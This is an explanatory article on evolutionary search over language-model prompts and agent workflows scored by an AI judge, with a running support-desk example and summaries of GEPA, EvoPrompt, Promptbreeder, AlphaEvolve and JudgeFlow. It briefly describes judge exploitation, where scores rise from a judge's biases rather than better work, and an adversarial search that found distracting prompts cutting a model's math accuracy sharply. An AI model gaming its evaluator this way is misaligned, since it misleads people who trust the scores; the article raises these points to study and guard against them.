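# Evolutionary search over prompts and agent workflows with an AI judge as the fitness function

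## What is being evolved, and where does the judge come in?

Evolutionary search over prompts and agent workflows is a way to improve software that runs on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) without retraining the model. Such software sends the model written instructions, called prompts, and uses the text it returns. The search makes variants of the prompts, or of the program around them, and scores each variant's results on example tasks. It then drops the weak variants and makes new ones from the strong. In terms borrowed from biology, the variants form a population, the changes are mutations, and the score is fitness. In the best-known systems, fixed code computes the score. Code is of little use when someone has to read the output to assess its quality, as with a reply to an angry customer. In those cases a language model, called the judge, can do the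 scoring.

### The pipeline and its parts

A pipeline is a program that makes one or more language-model calls, possibly with tools such as a search engine, to do a task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, their paper on a prompt optimizer of that name, have a compact notation for it. Slightly simplified, a pipeline is a pair

Φ = (M, C)

where M is a list of modules and C is the control flow. A module is a point at which the program calls a model. It has a prompt, π, and a set of model weights, θ, which are the numbers that the model acquired in training. The control flow is ordinary code that determines which module runs next and passes the output of one to another.

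Retraining changes θ, whereas GEPA rewrites only the prompts. Other systems rewrite C as well. Leaving θ fixed is appealing partly because many users can't retrain the largest models, while anyone who can call a model can change the text they send it. A component is anything the search may change, such as a module's prompt, a tool description, a code step or the order of steps. A candidate is one complete version of the pipeline, with all its components fixed.

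An imaginary web shop that sells kitchen appliances answers its support tickets with three modules. *Classify* reads the ticket and picks a label such as delivery, refund or fault. *Retrieve* turns the ticket and the label into a search query, which ordinary code uses to fetch three help articles. *Reply* reads the ticket and the articles and writes the answer to the customer. The modules run in that order, without branches or loops. Each starts with a one-sentence prompt that an engineer wrote in a hurry, and at first the search may change only those three prompts.

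In the GEPA experiments, evolution turned a one-sentence prompt into a page of advice. The prompt was for a module that wrote the second search query in a question-answering system, and it originally read, in full, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved version included a warning against paraphrasing the question and an explanation that the missing documents often concern a broader entity than the one the first search found. In its example, the first search found a small parish, but the question was about the wider region.

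### One generation

Suppose the shop's population (the set of candidates the search program currently keeps) has four members. A is the starting version, and each of the others differs from A in one prompt.

| Candidate | Difference from the starting version | Average judge score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 6.1 |
| B | *retrieve* prompt asks for the product name and the relevant policy | 7.4 |
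| C | *classify* prompt has two extra labels | 5.8 |
| D | *reply* prompt requires a concrete next step | 7.0 |

The program runs each candidate on the same twenty old tickets. After each run, the judge reads the ticket, the articles and the reply, and returns a grade with a sentence or two of comment. A rollout is one run of one candidate on one ticket, including its scoring. Each rollout takes three module calls and one judge call, so this generation of four candidates takes 80 rollouts and 320 model calls. The search compares and selects candidates by their fitness, which here is the average of the twenty grades. It keeps B and D and drops A and C.

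Two children fill the empty places. The first, E, comes from mutation, which changes one existing candidate. The program runs B on a handful of further tickets and gives a model the full records and the judge's comments. In two of the records, the reply promised a refund date that none of the articles contains, so the model adds a line to B's *reply* prompt forbidding dates that the articles do not give. This is reflective mutation, because the model uses records of past runs to rewrite the prompt. A simpler kind would only have the model paraphrase the old prompt. The other child, F, comes from a merge (or crossover), which combines parts of two or more candidates. F has B's *retrieve* prompt and D's *reply* prompt. The population is now B, D, E and F. If the program has stored the grades for B and D, the next round needs only 40 rollouts.

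*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran essentially this loop on single prompts. Its fitness function was a programmatic metric, meaning a score computed by fixed code, which was accuracy for the classification tasks. It started from a mix of human-written and model-written prompts. In the genetic version, a model combined two parent prompts and then altered the result, repeating this until there were N children. The method then kept the best N prompts from the children and the N existing prompts combined.

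Search programs differ in selection pressure, which is how strongly they favour higher scores. The shop's rule applies strong pressure, since A and C leave no descendants. Guo and colleagues apply weaker pressure when choosing parents. A prompt's chance of being chosen is its score divided by the total of all the scores. On the shop's numbers, that would give B a 28% chance at each draw and C, the worst of the four, 22%. Most of the pressure in their method comes afterwards, when only the top half is kept. How much pressure is wise depends on how far one trusts small differences in score. Twenty grades from a somewhat erratic judge could easily produce a gap like the 0.4 points between D and B by luck.

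Luck is also why the tickets are split by use. Suppose the shop has a hundred tickets. Thirty are feedback cases, whose records the rewriting model may read, twenty are selection cases, which decide the survivors, and fifty are held-out cases, which go unused until the search is over. A winner picked from dozens of candidates on the same twenty tickets will tend to have been lucky on them, so its score on the held-out fifty is more reliable. GEPA uses such a split, with a separate test set at the end. *JET* (2026) describes an especially strict version in which the candidates are themselves judge programs, rewritten by a proposer model. One data set picks the next parent, a private set picks the final program, and a third is used only for reporting. Fitness is computed programmatically as the average gap between the judge's scores and known rewards.

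Papers use these labels differently, so it helps to check how each one used its data. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) calls the set it uses to compute fitness "held-out", though in the sense above those are selection cases. Held-out tickets also only protect against a candidate scoring well by luck on particular tickets. If the same judge grades them, it can repeat the errors it made during selection.

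### Why a model gives the score

In GEPA's notation, the score is a function μ that takes the pipeline's output and some information about the case, such as a correct answer, a grading guide or a set of unit tests, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The goal is to find the prompts with the highest expected μ on tasks of the same kind, within a fixed budget of rollouts. The function μ doesn't have to be code. Broadly, a judge is a language model whose verdict on outputs or candidates supplies all or part of the fitness.

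Code is the better choice for the shop's *classify* module. A ticket about a refund either gets the label "refund" or does not, and an exact match against a stored label checks this at almost no cost. The *reply* module has no single correct answer. "Expect your money within five working days of our receiving the kettle" and "Once the kettle reaches us, the refund takes up to a week" may both be good replies, but an exact-match test would fail at least one of them. Softer programmatic metrics reward overlap in wording with reference texts. The *Good Optimizer* experiments on prompts used two of these as the fitness function, ROUGE-L for dialogue summaries and SARI for simplified sentences. But "we can refund this kettle" and "we cannot refund this kettle" overlap almost completely even though they mean opposite things to the customer.

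So designers tend to use a judge when code can't score the output. *Solve it with EASE* (2025) describes a framework for generating and refining solutions with language models, in which the evaluator can delegate to a model when the criteria are things like clarity, coherence or aesthetics. *Agent-GWO* (2026) uses both kinds of score. When a benchmark has correct answers, fitness is mainly exact match, and the judge only breaks ties. When there are none, fitness is a weighted sum of the judge's marks for logic, creativity and completeness, averaged over three runs to reduce variation.

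A judge can supply text as well as a score. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) divides a judge's output into the result, an explanation of it, and feedback, meaning suggestions for improvement. In evolutionary search, the score determines which candidates survive, and the text guides the next mutation, as with the refund dates. Code can sometimes provide feedback too, as when a compiler returns an error message. But when the judge supplies both the score and the text, its mistakes affect both selection and mutation. If it is biased toward long replies, it will give them higher grades and also advise the rewriting model to ask for more detail. The shop's scores would then rise while its customers got longer replies that were no more useful. Judge exploitation is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better work.

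### From human raters to model judges

Evolutionary search guided by human taste is older than language models. In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, Sims (1991) had a program vary images, textures and plant shapes, and a user directed their evolution by choosing among the results on sight. In his museum installation *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993), a supercomputer showed sixteen images on an arc of screens, and visitors stood on sensors in front of the ones they wanted to survive and reproduce. Takagi (2002), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed the field that grew up around such systems and defined it as evolutionary computation that optimizes systems based on subjective human evaluation, a definition that would need few changes today. These systems were limited by their human evaluators, who are slow and get tired, which keeps populations small and generations few.

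Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to vary programs and code to select among them. Their system, FunSearch, shows a frozen model two earlier programs in order of score and has it write a new one. An "evaluate" function then runs and scores the new program, and FunSearch discards programs that crash or take too long. They chose only problems that are easy to evaluate and hard to solve. One of these, the cap set problem, asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512, larger than any found before. The results took on the order of a million samples from the model, too many for any panel of human raters to score.

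AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves whole codebases rather than single functions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), credits it with a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices in 48 scalar multiplications and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds applications to DNA sequencing error correction, electricity grids and delivery routes. These are the company's own figures, but the range of applications is hard to dismiss, and all of them depend on automatic scoring. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, which rules out AlphaEvolve for people who cannot write one.

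In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to remove that condition with what they describe as an automated form of interactive evolution. One model breaks an instruction into yes-or-no requirements, another writes four solutions, and a judge marks each requirement as met or unmet. Fitness is the share of requirements met. The search runs for three rounds. The best solution passes unchanged into the next round, the top two become parents, and the judge's comments guide the revisions. On a benchmark of software-development tasks, the system satisfied 61.9% of requirements, against 39.9% for the strongest rival. Some of the other results are harder to interpret because the judge agent also supplied the final score on two of the four benchmarks, so gains there could partly come from exploiting the judge.

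### Prompts, workflows and answers

The population in that experiment consisted of solutions to one instruction, while the shop's consisted of versions of a pipeline that will have to handle next week's tickets. Papers call both "evolution" with a model in the loop, so readers can easily apply a result about one to the other without noticing.

The shop could evolve any of three things. The first is a reusable prompt, such as the one for *reply*. The second is the workflow, where a candidate might drop *classify* or add a module that checks the draft against the articles. The third is a single answer to one delicate ticket, where the shop would send the winner and discard the rest.

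Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, build a similar distinction into their software. If the user supplies no dataset, the candidate is the solution and the evaluator scores it directly, as in AlphaEvolve. If the user supplies training and validation examples, the search must return one artifact that does well on unseen inputs, as in GEPA. An intermediate mode takes a batch of related problems and returns a specialized solution for each. Using programmatic metrics, they report gains on test problems for prompts (from 46.67% to 60.00% on a mathematics competition) and for whole agents (from 32.5% to 89.5% on a set of visual puzzles).

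A method can have features from both sides of the boundary. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) evolves a short list of rules for planning, tool use and stopping. The list looks like a reusable prompt, which would need only one search, but *MOAE* repeats the search for every query. Each search takes seven full runs of the agent, and *MOAE* keeps the best run for that query.

The GEPA paper comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses its optimizer to produce low-level code for an AMD chip and deliberately lets it overfit by using the same full set of tasks for feedback and selection. The score, measured by running the code, was the share of the chip's vector capacity in use. The agent alone averaged 4.25%. The programs from the whole search averaged 30.52%, while one prompt from that search, applied to every task, averaged 26.85%. A single prompt therefore kept most of the gain, though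 its score was also measured on tasks the search had already seen.

The difference probably matters more when a judge does the grading. If the shop evolves a single answer and the judge misgrades it, the customer may receive a bad answer, and there are no held-out cases to check it against. If the shop evolves a prompt, grading errors on individual tickets partly cancel out over twenty tickets, but a consistent preference for long replies does not, and the prompt must still work on tickets that no one has written yet. In a workflow, changing one step also changes what every later step receives. The software-development result of Zhao and colleagues is therefore decent evidence that judge-driven selection can improve an answer, but rather weak evidence that it would give the shop a better reply prompt.

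## How are new variants generated?

The shop's search program needs new prompts to test. The procedures that generate them, called mutation operators, differ mainly in how much information they give the rewriting model. Some give it a single prompt to reword. Others give it several prompts, prompts with their scores, or full records of what went wrong.

### Rewording a prompt blind

The least informed operator needs no model. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes a search that shortens prompts by deleting random tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Each candidate is a string of ones and zeros marking which tokens stay, and a mutation flips some of the ones to zeros. The operator does nothing to keep the text readable, so the search relies entirely on selection to find good prompts.

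A model can generate variants by paraphrasing a prompt, and the results are at least sentences. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando et al., 2023) gives an example instruction for this, "Say that instruction again in another way", followed by a ban on reusing any of the original words. Given the shop's "Write a reply to the customer", a model might return "Compose an answer for the person who contacted us". The new wording can help because models are sensitive to phrasing. But the paraphrasing model isn't told that some replies invent refund dates, so it could fix that problem only by accident.

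Blind rewording also seems to stop producing improvements early. Fernando and colleagues note that the developers of APE, an earlier optimizer that generated prompts and resampled variations of them, saw quality level off after three rounds and gave up on further iteration. Paraphrasing is now used mostly to fill the starting population, where variety matters more than targeted changes.

### Combining prompts in EvoPrompt

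EvoPrompt's operators give the rewriting model more than one prompt at a time. In the genetic version, the model gets two parent prompts and a worked example of the procedure, but no scores or examples of the parents' mistakes. Guo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the prompts and ran them on either GPT-3.5 or Alpaca-7b, a small open model.

Some winning prompts contain details with no obvious purpose, such as the friend in the best prompt for sorting film reviews into five grades. It begins "Have your friend evaluate the movie they had just seen" and scored 52.26% on the test set, against 42.90% for a plain instruction written by people. An operator with no information about why a prompt works will copy such details into new variants as long as the score holds up.

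The other version of EvoPrompt adapts differential evolution, a method for optimizing lists of numbers. To improve a list x, the method takes three other lists from the population, a, b and c, and computes

y = a + F(b − c)

where F is a scaling factor. It then builds a trial list from some entries of x and some of y, and the trial replaces x if it scores better. The difference b − c sets the size of the step, so steps are large while the population is spread out and shrink as its members become alike.

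One sentence can't be subtracted from another, so the template has a model imitate each operation in words. Suppose the search has reached this *reply* prompt, which serves as x: "Read the ticket and the articles, then answer the customer."

| Step | What the model does | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the differences between two randomly drawn prompts (b and c) | "Answer politely and cite the article" and "Answer briefly and cite the article" differ in *politely* and *briefly* |
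| 2 | Mutates only those differences | *politely* becomes *warmly*; *briefly* becomes *in under 100 words* |
| 3 | Works the mutated parts into the current best prompt (a) | "Answer the customer warmly, in under 100 words, and end with a concrete next step" |
| 4 | Crosses the result with x | "Read the ticket and the articles, then answer the customer warmly, in under 100 words, and end with a concrete next step" |

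The program scores the new prompt and keeps whichever of the two is better. Every prompt in the population gets its turn as x.

The idea behind the first two steps is that prompts in the population have already survived selection. Wording that two of them share is probably doing some good, so the model leaves it alone and experiments where they disagree. (In the example, "cite the article" stays in the two donors but never reaches the child, because neither the best prompt nor x contained it.)

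Guo and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the template, using programmatic metrics throughout. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the full template reached 75.55% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 69.87% when the model could mutate both prompts in full, 69.82% when a random prompt replaced the best one, and 69.07% when the third step was skipped. The genetic version scored 70.55%, so each change removed differential evolution's advantage. On text simplification, all the variants scored within half a point of one another.

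That advantage mostly did not hold when Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search*, reran both operators with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that did both the rewriting and the tasks. The genetic version won on seven of ten tasks, including the subjectivity task, where it scored 84.10% against 80.75%. Both studies changed several things at once, so the cause is uncertain, but one plausible reason is that four steps are harder for a small model to follow than two.

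### Evolving the instructions for mutation

In EvoPrompt a person writes the mutation instructions once and they stay fixed. Promptbreeder lets them evolve too. Fernando and colleagues write the basic mutation as

P′ = LLM(M + P)

where P is a task prompt, M is a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and the plus sign means joining the two texts. The same operation, one level up, gives

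M′ = LLM(H + M)

where H is a "hyper-mutation" prompt that asks for a better mutation prompt.

A member of the population typically consists of two task prompts, applied in sequence, and their mutation prompt. The program draws two members at random, compares their accuracy on a batch of 100 training questions, and overwrites the less accurate one with a mutated copy of the other. It scores mutation prompts only indirectly, through the task prompts they accompany, so a mediocre mutation prompt can spread because its task prompts happened to do well.

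For each mutation, the program picks one of nine operators at random. One is the paraphrase already described, and another shows the model a set of parents so that it can pick up patterns among them. A third ignores the parents, gives the model the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:", and takes the first hint as the new prompt. This lets the search return to the original problem when the population has drifted from it.

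With Google's PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.2% for a rival method that used one fixed mutation prompt. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", so the evolved operators found an effective prompt, but one that reflects little understanding of the task. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of self-modification, which was tested together with about eight other design choices.

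Promptbreeder's self-improvement is also limited. *SePO* (2026) points out that H is hand-written and never changes, and that each run starts from scratch on a new task. SePO first evolves the system prompt of the prompt-writing agent on a pool of many tasks, then reuses that agent on particular ones. If the shop did this, what it learned about improving *reply* could help with next year's returns assistant.

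### Reflective mutation: GEPA's loop

All of these operators work from prompts alone. GEPA (Agrawal et al.) also gives the rewriting model evidence about what a prompt did. It starts with a pool of one candidate, the initial pipeline, and repeats the following loop until the rollout budget runs out.

1. Choose a parent from the pool, at random but favouring candidates that score best on many individual selection cases.
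2. Choose one module of the parent, taking the modules in rotation.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch, a small random sample of the feedback cases. The experiments used three cases.
4. Collect the trace of each run (what each module received, reasoned and returned), the score, and any text that explains the score.
5. Show all this to a model together with the module's current prompt, and ask it to work out what caused the successes and failures and to write a better prompt.
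6. Run the child on the same three cases. If its average score is higher than the parent's, add it to the pool and run it on all the selection cases. Otherwise discard it.

At the end GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection cases.

In the shop, suppose the parent is F, the merged candidate from the first generation, and it is *retrieve*'s turn. F's *retrieve* prompt is "Write a search query with the product name and the relevant policy." The minibatch contains these three tickets.

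| Ticket | Query from *retrieve* | Judge's grade and comment |
|---|---|---|
| "My BrewPro 300 leaks. Can I send it back?" | BrewPro 300 returns policy | 3: the customer has a kettle, but the reply explains how to descale a coffee machine |
| "Where is my parcel?" | parcel delivery times | 8: clear and correct |
| "My CrispMate stopped working after a year." | CrispMate guarantee policy | 4: the reply leaves out the two-year guarantee on toasters |

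The two bad replies look like failures of *reply*, but the traces show that *reply* never received the right articles. The help pages are organized by type of product, and *retrieve* searched for model names. The rewriting model proposes:

> Write a search query with the product type and the relevant policy. The help articles use "kettle" or "toaster" instead of model names, so translate model names first. The BrewPro 300 is a kettle and the CrispMate is a toaster.

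On the same tickets, the child scores 7, 8 and 7. This raises the average from 5.0 to 7.3, so the child goes on to the twenty selection cases. The shop uses the small test to limit a rejected child to six rollouts, compared with 26 in all for an accepted one.

The small test is also weak, because three grades from an erratic judge can easily rise by chance. Worse, the child is tested on the same tickets that the model read when writing it, so a prompt that fits only those tickets would pass. The selection cases have to catch both problems. The rotation can also pick the wrong prompt. If it had been *classify*'s turn, the model would have had to improve a prompt that was not at fault.

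### What text adds to a score

A grade from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits of information, or roughly ten bits for three tickets. An average of 5.0 could come from any number of faults in any of the three modules. With only that number, any edit is a guess that takes more rollouts to test. The comment about the kettle and the coffee machine, read beside the trace, shows which module went wrong and what kind of change might help.

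Scoring functions often discard information about why a program failed. A compiler reports the line on which the failure occurred, for example, but the scoring function reduces that report to a zero. GEPA extends the scoring function to return the text along with the number. In the question-answering experiments, code lists the relevant documents that the pipeline has not yet found at each stage. In the instruction-following experiments, the feedback describes which constraints the answer met and which it broke. GEPA can also use human graders' explanations of their ratings. An AI judge's comments can serve the same purpose, but they are more likely to be wrong than code that compares a list of documents with a stored list.

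It's harder to say how much of GEPA's success comes from text feedback. Agrawal and colleagues gave the same scores and feedback to Trace and TextGrad, two other optimizers that can read text, and GEPA still did better on average. The feedback therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how GEPA chooses parents also matters.

### Longer prompts and leftovers from old cases

The last sentence of the new *retrieve* prompt describes two products that happened to be in the minibatch. It is true and may even help, but after fifty such rewrites the prompt could become an incomplete product catalogue.

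GEPA encourages prompts to grow by instructing the rewriting model to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the module may not have it later. A template in *LEVI* (2026), which uses evolutionary search on both code and prompts, calls for a version "richer and more specific" than the current one, with representative examples and explicit rules. Neither quoted instruction mentions removing anything. The evolved search-query prompt that grew from one sentence to a page includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks very much like a leftover from one training question.

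Some evidence suggests that this does less harm than one might fear. Agrawal and colleagues compared scores on selection and held-out cases and found that GEPA's instructions carried over to new cases better than earlier work on prompt optimization would have suggested. Its prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which fills prompts with worked examples. But MIPROv2's prompts are unusually long, so the comparison is little evidence of how much GEPA's prompts grow from the starting prompt.

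Another experiment in the same paper reversed GEPA's fitness function to search for prompts that made a model fail at competition mathematics. The prompts had to keep the task intact and could only add material. The search found a prompt with a few pieces of trivia, including that honey never spoils, which reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Ordinary clutter should do far less damage, since the search was looking for the worst case. But irrelevant sentences in a prompt can still do harm, and an operator that only adds text will produce some.

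### Which models make good operators?

The choice of rewriting model matters as much as the template, and the model that solves problems best is not always the best rewriter. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* compares 15 models on eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and the design of packing rules. Every model started from the same population and ran for 30 generations, twice per task, which produced about 72,000 candidates. Code computed the fitness scores on every task. The rewriting model received two or three parents with their scores, but no traces or comments, so this operator falls somewhere between EvoPrompt and GEPA.

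The study measured each model's performance without search as its best result from twelve direct attempts. This baseline explained about 10% of the variation in final scores across models and tasks. GPT-4o had the highest average on direct attempts, 53.3 on a normalized scale, and finished at 77.4. Mistral-24B-Instruct started seventh at 42.8 and finished first at 81.6. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter of the study's two Gemini models, finished first on the two prompt-writing tasks. The correlation between direct and final performance was only 0.06 on one of those tasks and 0.26 on the other.

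The study measured novelty as the distance between a new candidate and the most similar earlier one. Average novelty had practically no relation to the final score. The breakthrough rate, which is the share of generations that improved on the best score so far, was a better predictor. It explained about 20% of the variation, twice as much as direct ability.

This is partly true by construction, since a search that keeps beating its own record will tend to end with a good result. Two measurements on single mutations are more informative: the local refinement rate, which is the share of valid children that score higher than the parents the model saw, and the distance in meaning between parents and child. Larger distances went with worse final results, but that relation almost disappeared after controlling for the refinement rate. Big rewrites were bad mainly because they seldom improved on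 the parents. Good operators made modest changes that often worked, and their candidates gradually gathered in one region of the solution space. Novelty helped within such a region but mostly did not help in a scattered population.

To test whether refinement causes success, the researchers had a second model write some of the children. They chose models with similar direct ability but a lower refinement rate. As the second model's share rose, results on route planning and packing got steadily worse. The effect was weaker and less consistent in prompt writing, the task closest to the shop's. The researchers acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the refinement rate.

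None of the models dates from 2026, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today. The advice to test a model as an operator rather than rely on its general reputation is probably still useful. The study did not test reflective mutation, but it also seems well suited to steady refinement because it changes one module in response to specific faults.

Good operators mostly produce small gains. Code computed these scores, so the search had a fair chance of detecting such gains, but if the shop's judge gives the same reply a 7 one time and an 8 another, the noise will hide many of them.

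### Checking the operator's work

A model may also fail to follow a mutation template. It might overlook a difference between two prompts, or add unneeded text that ends up in the child prompt. Grießhaber and colleagues tried three remedies on EvoPrompt's operators.

The simplest remedy splits the template so that the model receives one instruction at a time and sees its earlier answers. Differential evolution then takes four exchanges, and the genetic version takes two. A second remedy adds a judge, which reads the instruction and the response and answers "good" or "bad" with an explanation. After a "bad", the model tries again, up to three times, and if every attempt fails, the program uses the last one. The judge checks only whether the operator followed its instructions, which is a much narrower question than whether the new prompt is good. Fitness is still computed programmatically,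 without the judge. In the third remedy, people read the operator's output and improve the template and its examples by hand.

The table gives the mean change in test score over ten tasks, in percentage points, with the worst and best task in brackets.

| Change to the operator | Differential evolution | Genetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | +1.20 (−0.35 to +3.00) | +0.68 (−0.88 to +2.55) |
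| Judge, with the template in one piece | +0.34 (−0.86 to +2.80) | +0.65 (−0.22 to +1.79) |
| Judge, added to separate steps | +0.87 (−0.18 to +2.58) | +0.97 (−0.35 to +3.20) |
| Template improved by people | +1.67 (+0.15 to +3.40) | +0.75 (−0.18 to +2.20) |

Using separate steps and the judge together adds about 2.1 points for differential evolution and 1.7 for the genetic version. The judge helps more when it checks one step at a time, presumably because it no longer has to pass or fail a long answer as a whole. People improved differential evolution in two rounds, the first of which added 1.11 points. Having people correct outputs the judge had rejected did not help consistently, and the paper omits those results.

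These effects are small, and nearly every range includes a task on which the change made results worse. The researchers attribute some of the variation between tasks to the randomness of evolution. Using separate steps plus a judge improved the average result for all seven models tested, but none had more than eight billion parameters. A much larger model may follow the template well enough that there is little for the checks to correct.

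An operator can also follow its instructions and still produce a prompt that nobody should use. A paraphrase might soften "never promise a refund date" to "be careful with refund dates", and the judge that grades the replies might not lower their scores. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a defence against this in a search much like the shop's, with crossover, mutation, and fitness from a mixture of models and fixed rules. It treats business rules as hard constraints. Before selection, the program either filters out a prompt that violates one or gives it a fitness of zero, so higher accuracy can't get it into the next generation. The protection depends on how well the program detects violations, and the shop would have to decide whether "be careful" counts as one.

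## How can the search change a whole workflow and not only one prompt?

The operators described so far rewrite only prompts, so the shop's pipeline still runs *classify*, *retrieve* and *reply* in that order. Better wording can't fix every fault. A prompt can include an instruction not to invent refund dates, but the pipeline needs another step to catch any that the model invents anyway. To add that step, the search has to change the control flow, which is the C in GEPA's notation.

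### Graphs and code

A search program can store a workflow as a graph. Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, which describes a system for scientific computing, write a workflow as

W = (A, E)

where A is a set of agents, each with its own prompt and tools, and E is the set of arrows that carry one agent's output to another. The arrows never lead back to an earlier agent. Mutation edits the graph, for example by inserting an agent or redirecting an arrow.

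The alternative is to store the workflow as ordinary program code, in which each step is a function call. A model mutates the workflow by rewriting the program, so a single mutation can change anything that a programmer could. According to *JudgeFlow* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), graphs without cycles are easier to optimize but have trouble with loops and branches, while code handles both but makes it harder to tell which part caused a failure. As a compromise, *JudgeFlow* builds workflows from sequence, loop and branch blocks, which a search can add, remove or modify one at a time.

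| Change | Example in the shop | In a graph | In code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | Check the dates in the draft | Insert a node after *reply* | Add a function call |
| Remove a step | Drop *classify* | Delete the node and join its neighbours | Delete the line and every use of the label |
| Reorder steps | Search first, then label the ticket | Redirect the arrows | Swap the lines |
| Change a tool | Search old replies instead of help articles | Edit the node's list of tools | Call a different function |
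| Replace a model call with code | Choose the label by keyword | Change the node's type | Write the keyword rules |

*VeriEvolve* (2026) allows much less structural change. Its workflows have five nodes, for understanding the task, planning, executing, inspecting the result and post-processing. Each node has a growing pool of alternative prompts or behaviours, and a candidate uses one alternative from each active node. Three alternatives per node give 243 candidates, but all of them keep the steps in the same order.

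Suppose the shop stores its workflow as code, and the records show that *reply* still invents a date now and then. The rewriting model might propose this program, in which the fourth, fifth and sixth lines are new:

```
label    = classify(ticket)
articles = search_help(retrieve(ticket, label))
answer   = reply(ticket, articles)
invented = dates_in(answer) - dates_in(articles)
if invented:
    answer = reply(ticket, articles, avoid=invented)
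return answer
```

The check is plain code, so it adds a model call only when it finds a date that the articles do not contain. But if an article has "seven days" and the draft has "a week", the check may raise a false alarm and trigger a second draft that is no better. The search has to run the new candidate to test whether the check helps more often than it hurts.

### Keeping candidates runnable

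A bad edit to a workflow can stop it from running at all, whereas a bad prompt still produces some text. If a mutation deletes *classify* but *retrieve* still needs a label, every ticket fails. In *FlowScout* (2026), a workflow that uses tools is valid only if its steps call tools that exist, its connections form a graph that can run, and at least one complete path leads from the input to the final response.

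Some searches try to prevent invalid candidates. *MermaidFlow* (2025) stores workflows in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, and defines edits that keep a valid workflow valid. It still runs a checker on new candidates, presumably because a model that writes an edit can break the rules. *EvoFlux* (2026) compiles and checks each workflow before running it. If something fails, it gives the planning model a short description of the error and lets it attempt a repair, up to a limit.

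None of this catches a workflow that runs but achieves nothing. For example, a date check that looks only for "12 March" will pass every draft that says "12/03", and the program will show no errors.

### Finding the faulty step

When a workflow produces a bad reply, the search has to select which module to change, a problem called credit assignment. GEPA avoids this problem by changing the modules in turn.

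In JudgeFlow, a judge assigns the blame. For each failed case it reads the workflow, the question, the correct answer and the output of every block. It then ranks the blocks from 1, the most responsible for the failure, to M, the least. The program adds up the ranks over all T failures and picks the block with the lowest total:

B = argminₖ Σₜ rₖ(t)

where rₖ(t) is the rank of block k in failure t. Suppose four of the shop's tickets fail. The judge ranks *retrieve* 1, 1, 2 and 1, *reply* 2, 3, 1 and 3, and *classify* 3, 2, 3 and 2. The totals are 5, 9 and 10, so the search works on *retrieve*. A model looks at some of the failures that the judge blamed mainly on that block, then modifies it, removes it or adds a new block next to it.

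Adding up ranks reduces the effect of occasional misjudgments, but not of a consistent tendency, such as blaming the last step because the failure becomes visible there. The judge must also rank one block first even when two blocks fail only in combination. It also has the correct answer to compare against, which the shop doesn't have for its replies.

Ma and colleagues tested JudgeFlow with GPT-4o mini on two mathematics and two coding benchmarks. It averaged 82.2%, compared with 80.8% for MermaidFlow, the best competing method. Answer keys and tests determined each workflow's fitness, so the judge's errors could waste effort but could not raise a bad workflow's score.

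*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) deals with workflows whose parts come from different roles, such as one that designs steps and another that creates tools. It charges each role

c = −|F| / |V|

where V is the set of steps that the role wrote and F is the subset that caused the failure. A role with one faulty step out of four is charged −0.25, and a role whose only step was faulty is charged −1. The arithmetic is simple, but the charge is only as good as the identification of F.

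### ADAS and AFlow

Later papers usually compare their systems with two from 2024, ADAS and AFlow. In ADAS, by Hu, Lu and Clune, a model called the meta-agent writes new agents as code and keeps an archive of the designs it finds. AFlow, by Zhang and colleagues, also represents workflows as code but supplies building blocks. According to *SPOGW* (2025), AFlow's basic unit is the "named node", which packages the settings for a model call. AFlow also has ready-made operators for common actions, such as generating or revising an answer.

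AFlow explores these workflows with Monte Carlo tree search, according to *BayesFlow* (2026). Each point in the tree is a workflow, and its branches are modified versions of it. The program picks a promising workflow, has a model write a new version, and runs that version. The result helps the program choose which workflow to modify next.

ADAS does poorly in later comparisons. *HyEvo* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores on five mathematics and coding benchmarks of 75.13% for ADAS, 77.50% for a single plain model call and 82.25% for AFlow. Ma and colleagues report the same order on four benchmarks. Developers of competing systems published both comparisons, and *HyEvo* takes its competitors' scores from an earlier paper, so these are not independent tests. It is still plausible, as they argue, that ADAS does poorly because a search that may write any program has a vast space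 to explore, and most changes to a working program make it worse. AFlow's operators narrow the space, but someone has to write them, and the search can only recombine what they provide.

### HyEvo: mixing model steps with code steps

HyEvo drops the operator library and lets the meta-agent write every step. A model step has a model, an instruction and a temperature, which controls how random the output is. A code step has a script and a description of its inputs and outputs.

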